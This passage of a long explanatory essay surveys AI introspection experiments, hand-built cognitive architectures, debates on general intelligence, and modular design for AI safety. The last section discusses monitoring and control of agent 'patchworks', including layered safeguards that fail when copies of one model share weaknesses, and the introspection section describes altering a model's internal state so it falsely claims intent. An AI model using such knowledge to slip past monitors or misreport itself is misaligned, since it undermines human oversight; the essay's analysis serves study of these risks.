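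The experiment was about what a model would do, but a dish's success also depends on the oven. Testing the host would require collecting its forecasts in advance and comparing them with the results. One common measure is the average of (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower is better. Suppose six of ten dishes succeed. If the host forecast 90% every time, it scores 0.33. If it forecast 60% every time, it scores 0.24, and its forecasts match the overall success rate but don't help anyone choose what to cook. If it forecast 90% for the six successes and 10% for the four failures, it scores 0.01, and it could have warned the visitor that the soufflé would probably fail.

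### Reporting what is going on inside

If the visitor asks why the host moved its bishop, the host can give a sensible reason even if that reason had nothing to do with the move. Language models learn from many examples of people explaining themselves, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a way round this that researchers at Anthropic used on Claude models. If you put a known "thought" into a model yourself, you can check whether the model reports it. The method works like this:

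1. Record the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text, while it responds to "Tell me about bread".
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. What remains is a pattern for bread.
3. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. While it answers, add the pattern to its activations, multiplied by a number that sets the strength.

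With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. When the researchers injected nothing, none of the standard models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials. Injecting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it more likely to say yes in general.

Lindsey set four conditions for calling a model's report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state it describes changes. The model can't have inferred it from its own earlier words. The model must also have registered that it was having the thought, so if the thought is about bread, a tendency to say "bread" isn't enough. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments support this last condition only indirectly.

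The model failed much more often than it succeeded. When the researchers injected "ocean", the model in one reply denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When they asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 words. Counting only coherent replies, and taking the best layer of each network for each measure, they found:

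| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right word | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Qwen named a specific wrong word 4,733 times, and about three-quarters of those guesses were "apple". If it had partly recognised the injected thought, its wrong guesses should have been related to that thought, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then make up an answer. They compare this to a well-known theory that people do much the same when they explain themselves.

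When the researchers injected a thought into some layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received one as to say that it had itself. Even with one of the better layers, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thought than to these control questions, so an effect remains, but it depends heavily on the wording and the layer.

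*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a two-stage circuit for introspective awareness, found mainly in the open model Gemma 3 27B. Some internal features make the model answer "no" by default. Others respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch the first group off, which lets the model say "yes". Naming the word relies on largely different mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

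Before the last phase of training, the circuit was missing, and Gemma's outputs reported a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The ability appeared after training that compared better answers with worse ones, but not after training that only imitated good answers. Training also seems to hide some of the ability, since removing the internal pattern behind refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

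A detector that registers a disturbance without identifying it is rather like Sloman's alarm system, and it relies on the kind of easily detected sign that a separate monitor could use. It would help the host to say "something is wrong with my reasoning about these mushrooms", but it wouldn't help much with identifying the problem.

### Noticing and correcting an error

Suppose a visitor moves one of the host's rooks while the host is in the kitchen, then asks, "Did you mean to do that?" A person would try to remember deciding on the move.

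In a similar test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked about it. Opus 4.1 normally said that the word was an accident. But when the pattern for bread was also injected into the activations from before the word appeared, the model said the word was intentional. Its answer apparently depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text. This is evidence of a useful kind of self-monitoring, but someone who can alter that internal state can get the model to claim it intended a word it never chose.

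Correcting an error also takes some control. In another experiment, researchers told models to write a sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not thinking about it. The models' internal pattern for the word was stronger when they were told to think about it than when they were told not to, but it was present in both cases. So the models could adjust their internal states on request, which is a small version of what Sloman's third layer does when it redirects the other layers.

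Occasionally a model corrected itself mid-sentence. After an injection of "amphitheaters", one model first denied any injected thought, then used the word, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. One reply isn't enough to estimate how often models correct themselves. Robots in home trials have also tried again after failing to pick something up, but this is easier because a camera can show that a toy is still on the floor.

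If the host noticed only 20% of its failures instead of 80%, the ten-step dinner's chance of success would fall from 75% to about 43%. Occasional self-monitoring would therefore save few dinners. This isn't a forecast for Claude, because spotting an injected word is a different task from spotting a collapsed soufflé.

### One box or several?

These experiments give a designer some reason to treat self-knowledge as separate from the skills it monitors. Models of similar strength differ widely in how often they guess, and researchers can make a model better at detecting injected thoughts without teaching it anything about the subjects of those thoughts.

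There is much less reason to treat self-knowledge as a single module, because detecting a thought and naming it rely on different mechanisms. Lindsey found that the layer that mattered most for recognising an unintended word came earlier than the one that mattered most for two of the other introspective abilities, and concluded that different forms of introspection probably work differently. A model could decline questions sensibly and still make up an explanation of why it moved a bishop. People are uneven too, and a guest who admits to not knowing wine may be bad at predicting when they will arrive.

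### Whether the host feels anything

A host could have all these abilities and it would still be an open question whether it had any experiences. Some philosophers think experience is the right kind of processing, and a few theories tie it to abilities much like these, such as having thoughts about one's own thoughts or sharing information through a global workspace. On that view, such a host might well feel something. Others reply that we can describe all the monitoring and reporting without mentioning feeling, so these functions alone don't settle whether the host feels anything. Some of them think experience requires a living body. Sloman suspects the question itself is part of the trouble, because "consciousness" covers a loose collection of abilities with no agreed core.

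The host's own testimony wouldn't settle the question. In one of Anthropic's trials, Claude correctly reported an injected thought about loudness and described it as "overly intense". The researchers could confirm that the thought was there and was about loudness, but they had no way to check whether anything had been intense.

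## Built by hand or formed by training

The dinner host needs parts that remember the rice, notice the gas and recognise when it can't answer a question about mushrooms. Engineers can write these parts by hand, or they can train a network on many examples, though the parts may not form. Researchers spent decades writing parts by hand, and their best-known designs looked nothing like a list of skills.

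### One working cycle

A cognitive architecture is a fixed, hand-designed framework of memories and processes meant to support all of a mind's abilities. Two of the best known are ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed mainly to model how people think, and Soar, which was designed for general intelligence. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom wrote the first version of Soar in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). To make Soar cook, a programmer adds rules and facts about cooking rather than a cooking module, and Soar applies them with the same machinery it would use for rules about chess.

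Soar keeps its picture of the present situation in working memory. Its know-how is in procedural memory, in rules of the form "if these things are true, do this". *CogRec* (2025), which describes a recommendation program that uses Soar, divides the working cycle into five phases. In the dinner host, one cycle might go like this:

1. Input: the vision system adds "the sauce is boiling hard" to working memory, which already contains the goal of eating at eight and the fact that it is the host's move.
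2. Propose: every rule that matches the situation fires at once. One proposes turning down the heat, and another proposes moving a rook.
3. Select: other rules supply preferences, such as that a pan about to boil over comes before a game. Soar picks one action.
4. Apply: further rules carry out the choice by putting a command for the arm into working memory.
5. Output: the arm turns the knob, and its status changes from "busy" to "success".

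Researchers who model people this way assume that one cycle of choosing and applying an action takes about a twentieth of a second. Longer tasks, such as planning a menu, must therefore take many cycles in a row.

When no rule proposes anything, or two proposals tie, Soar treats the failure as an impasse. It opens a substate, a temporary workspace that records why it is stuck, and runs the same cycle there (Laird, 2022, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*). If the sauce splits, for example, the host might recall that mayonnaise also splits and that whisking in a little water can rescue it. A process called chunking then combines the steps that led to the answer into a new rule, so the next time a sauce splits, the host starts whisking in water straight away.

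ACT-R learns in a similar way, but it merges pairs of rules that fire one after the other. The merged rule starts with a low rating and has to form again several times before it replaces the originals. Soar needs to learn a rule only once, and Laird reports that researchers had to change this when they wanted Soar to learn at a human pace.

Both systems also need to find the right fact in long-term memory, which was Fodor's problem. They favour facts that have been useful recently and often. ACT-R's usual formula is

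activation = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …),

where each t is the number of seconds since one use of the fact. If the host used the visitor's name 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, its activation is ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.5. A fact that the host last used nearly three hours ago, and only once, has an activation of about −4.6. This is a cheap and sensible guess about relevance, but it would rank knowledge about gas leaks very low in a house that has never had one. Activation also spreads from whatever is in working memory to related facts, which helps if somebody has stored the link between the smell and the danger.

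### Five boxes

In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere proposed a Common Model of Cognition, drawn from what ACT-R, Soar and a third architecture called Sigma had in common. It has five parts: perception, movement, working memory, procedural memory for know-how, and declarative memory for facts and experiences. Nearly all communication between them goes through working memory. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) lists other shared assumptions, including that a few modules serve every task and that the system looks for good enough decisions rather than the best possible ones. The model has no separate module for planning, language or thinking about oneself, so all of these have to come from the same cycle.

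There is some evidence that people work like this. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021) cites brain scans of 200 people doing seven tasks, in which activity across brain areas fitted the model's parts and connections. This fit doesn't rule out other models, though.

All five parts are support modules, and they would pass McDermott's renaming test because their workings are spelled out. The problem is that none of them contains any information about sauces.

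de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, compare an architecture to a car assembly line. The line fixes the order of the work, so that the axle goes on before the wheels, but a person or a robot can tighten the bolts. They define an architecture as a plan of which modules exist and how they connect, without the methods inside them. Soar goes further than that, because its methods run. But somebody still has to supply the knowledge, and a host that lacks any useful knowledge about split sauces will only reach another impasse inside the first.

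The Common Model is also weak on self-knowledge. The host's rules can't read the activation of its own memories, so the host can't check how well it remembers something before answering. Laird suggests letting rules read activation as a rough measure of confidence. He also lists abilities that neither system has, such as sensing that a name is on the tip of your tongue.

### What the architectures have done

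Hand-designed architectures have been useful in limited settings. In 1997 a Soar program flew simulated military aircraft in a large American training exercise, and Anderson's group used ideas from ACT-R to build mathematics tutors for schools. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) cites work that used Soar to control robots and ACT-R to model human error. In each case people wrote down the knowledge the job required, and the architecture didn't go on to become a general mind.

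Researchers still use both systems, often together with language models. In *CogRec*, Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse, then turns the answer into a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (November 2026) also combines language models with the old architectures, and *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (November 2026) is about proving mathematically that a model of this kind behaves as intended.

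This is a sensible use of Soar, but it reverses the original plan. Soar was supposed to produce general intelligence, and now it queries a trained network whenever it needs common sense. The arrangement is also risky, because a bad answer about the sauce could become a permanent rule too.

### Yudkowsky's five levels

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) proposed a more ambitious design. He thought AI researchers had failed because they kept looking for one simple principle behind intelligence. He compared the parts of a mind to organs. The heart isn't specialised for catching prey, but a hunter can't catch any without it. In the same way, a mind needs many parts that do internal jobs and depend on one another.

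He divided general intelligence into five levels, each built on the one below:

| Level | What it contains | Where it comes from | Example in the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs and data | Programmers write it | The software that runs everything else |
| Sensory modalities | Systems such as sight, which can also form mental images | Programmers can write much of it | Finding the edge of a pan |
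| Concepts | Reusable categories | Learned from experience | "Burned" |
| Thoughts | Temporary combinations of concepts | Formed as needed | "The sauce has burned" |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts | Formed as needed | Working out how to save dinner |

Yudkowsky illustrates the levels with a triangular light bulb, which most people can picture at once although they have never seen one. He pictured a glass pyramid with rounded edges. To form this image, his mind had to pick out shape as the relevant part of "triangular", turn a flat figure into a solid one, and round off the edges because sharp glass cuts. A program that stores "triangular" and "light bulb" only as labels cannot do any of this.

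Yudkowsky considered skipping levels the worst mistake in AI. Programmers who didn't know how to add might try to build a calculator by typing in every sum of two 32-bit numbers, which would take about 18 billion billion entries. He thought many of AI's troubles with common sense came from this mistake, because programmers were writing down individual conclusions that people reach by imagining the situation. He considered the second-worst mistake to be writing by hand what a system should learn. People evolved the ability to see, but not a description of butterflies, and a programmer's description would lack the richness of a concept formed from many butterflies.

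As a building plan, this has large gaps. Yudkowsky says a concept must, among other things, apply to an image, combine with other concepts, and form from experience, but he doesn't say how to build something that does all three at once. He also warns that having five levels isn't enough unless they are the right five.

His second warning has held up better than his first. The general systems of 2026 did learn their concepts, and a network that generates images can readily draw a triangular light bulb. But engineers built these systems largely by applying one training method on an enormous scale, which is close to the kind of simplicity he distrusted. A simple training method may produce complex machinery, though, so he could still be right about what a mind contains.

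### A childhood for Cog

Other writers concluded that engineers would have to leave most of the design to learning. Dennett (1994), in *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot*, saw no reason in principle why a robot couldn't be conscious. He argued that people, like robots, are made only of matter, and that there is nothing magical about being born rather than manufactured. He thought the obstacle was the amount of work. Building a complete adult robot might take far too much, and it might be much easier to build an infant one and let it grow up.

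Dennett compared this with making the film *Schindler's List* without actors. Every frame is a grid of grey dots, so animators could in principle have drawn the whole film, but it was much easier to film actors and let them supply the detail. Computers can now generate realistic scenes without actors, but they do it with models trained on footage of real people and places, so the example still supports his point.

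He was part of a team at MIT, led by Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein, that was building a humanoid robot called Cog. It had a head, a torso and two arms, and stood bolted to a base. The team planned to give it a modest set of inborn abilities and an "infancy" in which to learn the rest:

- Alarms would stop it from punching itself in the eye or banging its elbows, which had motors sticking out of them.
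- Faces would stand out from everything else it saw, and it would try to keep its "mother", a graduate student, looking at it.
- It would have no inborn language system, and would learn to speak from visitors who were willing to spend hours with it.
- Whatever one Cog learned, the team could copy into the next, which no human parent can do.

Dennett accepted a role for design. He pointed out that anything that can learn must start with a great deal it didn't learn. The team's question was how much had to be built in.

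Over about ten years, Cog learned some basic coordination, such as reaching towards things it saw, but it didn't learn to hold a conversation. Researchers also used it to study how poking an object can reveal where the object ends. Work on Cog had stopped by 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum.

This is weak evidence against artificial infancy, because Cog had so little computing power and memory. Its brain was roughly equivalent to 64 Macintosh II computers with a megabyte of memory each. A language model with 24 billion adjustable numbers, small by the standards of 2026, takes up about 750 times as much memory. Dennett had warned that the project would fail if the team had underestimated the computing power it needed by even a factor of ten.

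A machine that deals with people needs millions of facts about the world. Dennett thought that either programmers would enter them by hand, as Douglas Lenat's team was doing in a project called Cyc, or a robot would learn them by living in the world. Lenat's team kept going for decades and entered tens of millions of statements without producing a general mind. Dennett was right that learning would be more practical than writing everything down, but the systems that did acquire broad knowledge got most of it from text, without having a body or being raised by anyone.

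### Baum's case against both routes

In *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, Baum (2008) called writing such a program by hand "hopeless". He defined understanding a subject as the ability to quickly produce programs for new problems in it, which is close to defining generality as the ability to learn skills that nobody listed. He thought this understanding comes from finding a very compact program that handles a vast number of cases, because a compact program has to exploit what the cases have in common.

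His best example comes from biology. An engineer asked to program the growth of an arm might specify every bone, muscle, nerve and blood vessel separately. A mutation that lengthened a bone would then be useless without matching changes to everything else. In a real arm, the bones grow according to a short set of instructions, the muscles attach to whatever bone is there, and nerves and blood vessels grow toward the tissue that needs them. When one part changes, the others adjust.

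Baum gave several reasons why people can't write a mind this way:

- Finding the most compact program is, in general, a problem for which nobody knows a fast method.
- A mind seems to contain many ingenious modules, and working out each of them would take at least a doctoral thesis.
- People can't get the answer by observing themselves. You know why you are opening a word processor and what you expect it to do, but you can't see its code, and your access to your own mental modules is much the same.
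- Able people had tried. Winograd built SHRDLU, then later co-wrote a book on why nobody could craft a program that understands.

But Baum was just as pessimistic about leaving the whole job to a computer. Evolution had tested some 10⁴⁴ creatures, more than any simulation could, and he thought most other automatic methods would memorise their examples instead of learning anything general. As a compromise, he proposed that people choose the concepts and the order in which to build them, while software searched for the code.

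His case against hand design looks strong, except for the first reason. Finding the best settings for a neural network is also very hard in the worst case, yet training regularly finds settings that are good enough. His case against automatic methods has held up less well, partly because training doesn't have to repeat evolution. A language model learns from text written by people whose brains had already evolved, and training uses each error to adjust billions of numbers in a useful direction, whereas mutations are random. Memorising is a problem, as the scattered chess positions showed, but it didn't stop language models from becoming general.

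### The case that no route will work

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which argues that general AI is impossible however people try to build it. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument. In outline, it goes like this:

1. AI uses mathematics to model what the human brain does.
2. The brain is a complex system.
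3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. General AI is therefore impossible.

A complex system, in their sense, is something like the weather or an economy. Its behaviour depends on its history and doesn't settle into stable averages, so a model that fits last year's data may fail on this year's.

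Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith say only that complex systems don't fit any *known* type of mathematical model. Somebody might invent another type, and Landgrebe and Smith would need a proof to rule that out. He also notes that some of the experts they cite on complex systems think such systems can be understood.

In his second reply, which concerns the third step, he distinguishes emulating something, which means copying how it works, from simulating it, which only means getting the same results. For example, two programs can sort the same list correctly by different methods. Most AI researchers want a machine that thinks well enough, and don't mind if it does so differently from a brain. There is also no standard human brain to copy. Human intelligence varies, and a machine would only have to fall within the human range.

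Rapaport also objects to Landgrebe and Smith's demand for perfection. They think driverless cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have that reliability, and Rapaport thinks a better question is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. Waymo's cars now have fewer on ordinary streets, without any such proof.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a broader test. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

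An index of freelance work doesn't measure everything a mind can do, and an agent that fails on most projects can't yet replace the professionals. Landgrebe and Smith could say they never denied that machines could do particular jobs. But the result counts against their third step, because nobody had to predict a brain's behaviour to raise the score from 2.5% to 41.3%. Their argument also gives no reason to expect progress to stop at any particular point above that.

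Language is an even more awkward case for Landgrebe and Smith. According to Rapaport, they treat mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for general AI, and argue that no body of text could be adequate for learning it. But language models trained on text now discuss almost any subject. They can reply that this isn't mastery, but then they need to say what a model would have to do differently in conversation.

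### What forms inside a trained network

Even if training works where hand design didn't, the result may not have parts at all. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for parts in six open models with 24 to 123 billion adjustable numbers. They used 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each area with a different network in the human brain.

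To find the neurons that matter for a task, they did the following:

1. They wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.
2. They ran both through the model and recorded the output of each neuron.
3. They gave each neuron a score,

 importance = (output on the first problem − output on the second) × effect on the answer,

 where the last term is how much a small change in that neuron would shift the model towards the right answer.
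4. They added up the scores for all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons.

A neuron scores zero if it responds the same way to 15 and 16 or if it has no effect on the answer.

The overlap between two tasks is the number of top neurons they share, divided by the number that belong to either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same area and 3.0% for tasks in different areas. If each task has 2,000 top neurons, two tasks in the same area share about 460 of them, and two in different areas share about 120. Han and colleagues used a program to sort the tasks into four groups based only on these overlaps, and the groups nearly matched the four areas.

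To test whether the neurons mattered, they then disrupted the top neurons for one task while the model did a different task, giving each neuron the value it would have had on the other problem in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same area and by 2.5 points when they weren't.

| Area | Tasks | Overlap within area | Overlap with other areas | Loss within area | Loss in other areas |
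|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The results of one demonstration resemble the effects of brain injury. Han and colleagues asked a model how a rubber band that had spent days in a hot car would differ from a fresh one. When they switched off a larger set of its language neurons, it made grammatical mistakes but still got the physics right. When they switched off its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote good English but got the physics wrong.

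Results from GPT-2 suggest that the divisions between the four areas come from solving the problems rather than from differences in vocabulary, such as social problems mentioning people and physical ones mentioning objects. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on this older model, which could do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller. A model of the same size that couldn't reason would be a better comparison.

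The separation is also less sharp than the headline figures suggest. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons would share only about two, so even tasks in different areas overlap well above chance. When the top 5% of neurons are counted instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap is 14.1% within areas and 10.2% between them, although larger sets would overlap more anyway. The effect of disruption on social reasoning wasn't statistically significant. The size of the losses also depends on the method of disruption, which feeds the model misleading values. In one model, setting the formal-reasoning neurons to their average values instead reduced the loss within that area from 32.9 points to 8.0, although the pattern was the same.

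Still, nobody designed these divisions. Han and colleagues think interference is a more likely cause than energy saving. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require working out motives, bullet paths and alibis at once, and if they all used the same neurons, learning about one could damage what the model knows about another. Brains might have specialised regions because using fewer nerve cells saves energy, but nothing in training rewards a language model for using fewer neurons.

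The parts found in the experiment are much more like support modules than skill modules. A question about frying trout for a nervous guest would presumably use language, physical reasoning and social reasoning, plus arithmetic if the recipe had to be scaled up for more guests. None of the 46 tasks involved cooking or chess, so the experiment couldn't have found a module for either. Even two tasks in the same area typically share fewer than half of their top neurons, so narrower specialisation is possible.

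They are also modules only in the loose sense. The neurons for different areas sit in many of the same layers, have no common format for exchanging information, and aren't isolated from each other. An engineer couldn't replace the physical-reasoning part with a better one, the way they could replace a chess engine's list of legal moves.

### One method or many

All this reflects a disagreement about what general ability consists of. On the compact hypothesis, it comes from a few powerful methods that work on almost any problem. On the ensemble hypothesis, it is a large collection of special methods, and a mind looks general because it has so many. The skill-module plan can work only if something like the ensemble hypothesis is true. If the compact hypothesis is right, a builder could keep adding modules forever without including the few methods that matter.

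Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, describe intelligence as doing "more with less" and distinguish it from capability. A calculator is capable because it contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it can't adapt any of them to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician often calculates poorly but gets further by seeing that two different problems have the same structure. The paper's example is the inverse square law, under which an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. The same law applies to gravity, electric charge and sound.

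In one famous case, a language model with 6 billion adjustable numbers added three-digit numbers with 1% accuracy, while one with 13 billion reached 8% and one with 175 billion reached 80%. Many researchers described this as the sudden emergence of a new ability. Krakauer and colleagues reply that a jump in a test score doesn't show that anything inside the model has become simpler or better organised. An unfinished computer program can also go from doing nothing to working when somebody adds the last line.

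They find a model called OthelloGPT more interesting. It learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, yet it formed an internal representation of the board. But they cite later work suggesting that this representation may be a large collection of rules of thumb.

Kilov replies that if intelligence requires compact general principles, most people don't have much of it. In one well-known experiment, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would also damage the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one version, only 3 of 15 people found the answer without a hint, and perhaps only one of them had noticed the connection.

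Kilov gives many examples of experts whose skill doesn't transfer to other tasks. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Wally in a crowded picture. Garry Kasparov beat one opponent 4–0 at ordinary chess, but a month later, when both could use computers, he only drew 3–3. Kilov concludes that much of Kasparov's advantage had been in calculating tactics, which the computers now did for both players.

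Even a run of scientific discoveries may owe a lot to luck. Kilov says that if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The real figure is about 200, which strengthens the point.

Kilov concludes that an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialised modules with only weak links between them, would count as a general intelligence. It would work much as people do, but with more modules. This is the best defence of the skill-module plan so far, because Kilov doesn't claim that the modules would add up to something more elegant.

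But the tumour experiment also supports Krakauer and colleagues. When the researchers told people to use the story, everyone in one version solved the problem, and 76% in another found at least part of the answer. So most people could apply the general's idea to the tumour but had trouble noticing that it was relevant. A collection of sealed experts would have the same trouble, and the expert on fortresses couldn't help with the tumour even after a hint.

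The results from Han and colleagues don't fit either hypothesis neatly. Arithmetic and computer code share many important neurons, which suggests that the models reuse some of their methods. But the four areas are partly separate, so the models don't seem to rely on a single method for everything. They may have a few large parts with underlying connections. Both hypotheses could also be partly right, since one simple training method can produce a complicated collection of parts, just as evolution, also a simple process, produced the liver.

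The archipelago's main weakness is how it would gain new experts. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a person can learn from a few sentences what a monkey learns only through long practice. Suppose that after dinner the visitor explains a card game that her grandmother invented. A human guest would be playing within five minutes, though badly, but a host made of a million fixed experts would have no expert for this game.

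## What modular design offers for safety

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, want to predict what a system will do. This is easier if each part has a stated job, which gives them a reason to build a mind from parts even though training has produced far more capable systems than hand design.

A chess robot in Moscow broke a child's finger. A small module between such a robot's chess program and its arm could cut the power whenever the gripper pressed harder than it takes to lift a chess piece. The module wouldn't need to recognize fingers. An engineer could read its code, test it with a spring scale, make sure the chess program can't override it, and later replace it without changing the chess program.

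A trained network offers much less of this. Researchers can find partly separate circuits inside one, but they can't take a circuit out and test it on its own, so they judge the network mostly by its behaviour. Suppose a trained dinner host gets through 10,000 test dinners without cutting anybody. By a standard statistical rule, its true accident rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. In a million homes, that would mean up to 300 accidents a night, even if every real dinner resembled the tests.

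### Services instead of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. That picture began as an idealised model of human decision makers, and he thought real AI systems looked quite unlike minds. He proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general intelligence belongs to a large, flexible collection of services.

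A service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time. A very good translation service might need extensive knowledge of history and science, but once it has translated the page, it has no further goal that would give it a reason to resist being switched off. In Drexler's model, people can order agents as one kind of product, but progress doesn't depend on agents.

CAIS can also add skills that nobody put on the list, because developing new services is itself a service. If the visitor explains her grandmother's card game, the system can develop a new service to play it.

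The report appeared a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. Many readers took Drexler to mean that developers would train a separate model for each task. Developers mostly adapted a few general models to many tasks instead. Many companies now sell AI services, but a translation service that runs on a general model could also explain how to fry a trout. Its instructions and the software around it restrict it to translation, and those restrictions are easier to get around than a lack of ability would be.

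### Software that people can read

In 2024 the AI company Conjecture published a roadmap for what it called cognitive software. Conjecture complained that AI developers can make a system more capable without understanding it any better. It repeated a former Oracle employee's story about Oracle's database, whose code was so messy that changing one line meant running millions of tests. Conjecture thought AI was worse, because Oracle's engineers could at least test small pieces of the code separately.

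The company wanted to build large systems out of small, readable programs, each making limited use of a language model. It had begun developing a programming language for this, somewhere between ordinary code and written instructions to a model. In later stages, it planned to combine many such programs while keeping track of them, and to teach a model one thing at a time while checking what the model had learned. The final goal was "cognitive emulation", software that solves problems in steps people can follow.

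One inspiration was Voyager, a system that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote short programs, called skills, rather than controlling the game directly. Later skills could reuse earlier ones, and a person could read all of them. Some were sensible, such as "craftChest". Others had names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2" and "catchFiveFishSafely", which Conjecture gave as examples of how such a collection becomes unmanageable. The last is also a wishful mnemonic, since putting "Safely" in a program's name doesn't make the program safe.

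Conjecture described its language as an early proof of concept. Its most ambitious idea was a model that would first learn patterns of reasoning and then learn facts one by one, but the company couldn't afford to train it. No system built to the whole plan appears to have been released by December 2026.

### A general AI that nobody designed

Drexler's picture has since also been used as a warning. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general AI may first arrive as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general by itself. In one example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a fourth assigns the jobs and writes the summary.

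Standard formats already let agents from different companies find and use each other's skills. So a patchwork could grow gradually as people connect more agents, or suddenly if someone introduces a better program for distributing work. It might not need a central manager. Tomašev and colleagues worry less about people who set out to build a modular mind, since they could include safeguards. An unplanned system has no designer to do that, and nobody may notice when it becomes general. The researchers suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems their members can't, and for tight clusters that keep working together.

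One proposal has four layers of protection: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety measures for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. If each layer misses one problem in ten, and the misses are independent, only one problem in 10,000 gets past all four. If the layers all miss the same problems, one in ten gets through. Shared misses are a real danger where many agents are copies of one model, because copies are likely to have the same weaknesses.

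Part of the case for a patchwork is out of date. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could manage only software tasks of less than three hours. Single models have since become much more capable, so fewer jobs require a group. Tomašev and colleagues also made an argument about cost, which doesn't depend on that limit.

### Every input under 64 megabytes

Engineers can now check some kinds of parts far more thoroughly than they could when Drexler or Conjecture wrote. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Proofs like these used to take experts years.

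The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned these tests into theorems:

1. They restated what each test expects as an exact property of the compiled program. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
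2. Claude wrote a proof of the property, and patched bugs it found along the way.
3. The core of a proof checker called Rocq checked the proof.

The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the project. Nobody has to read those lines, because the checker verifies them automatically. This route to trust differs from Conjecture's. People need to understand what Claude proved, but not how it proved it.

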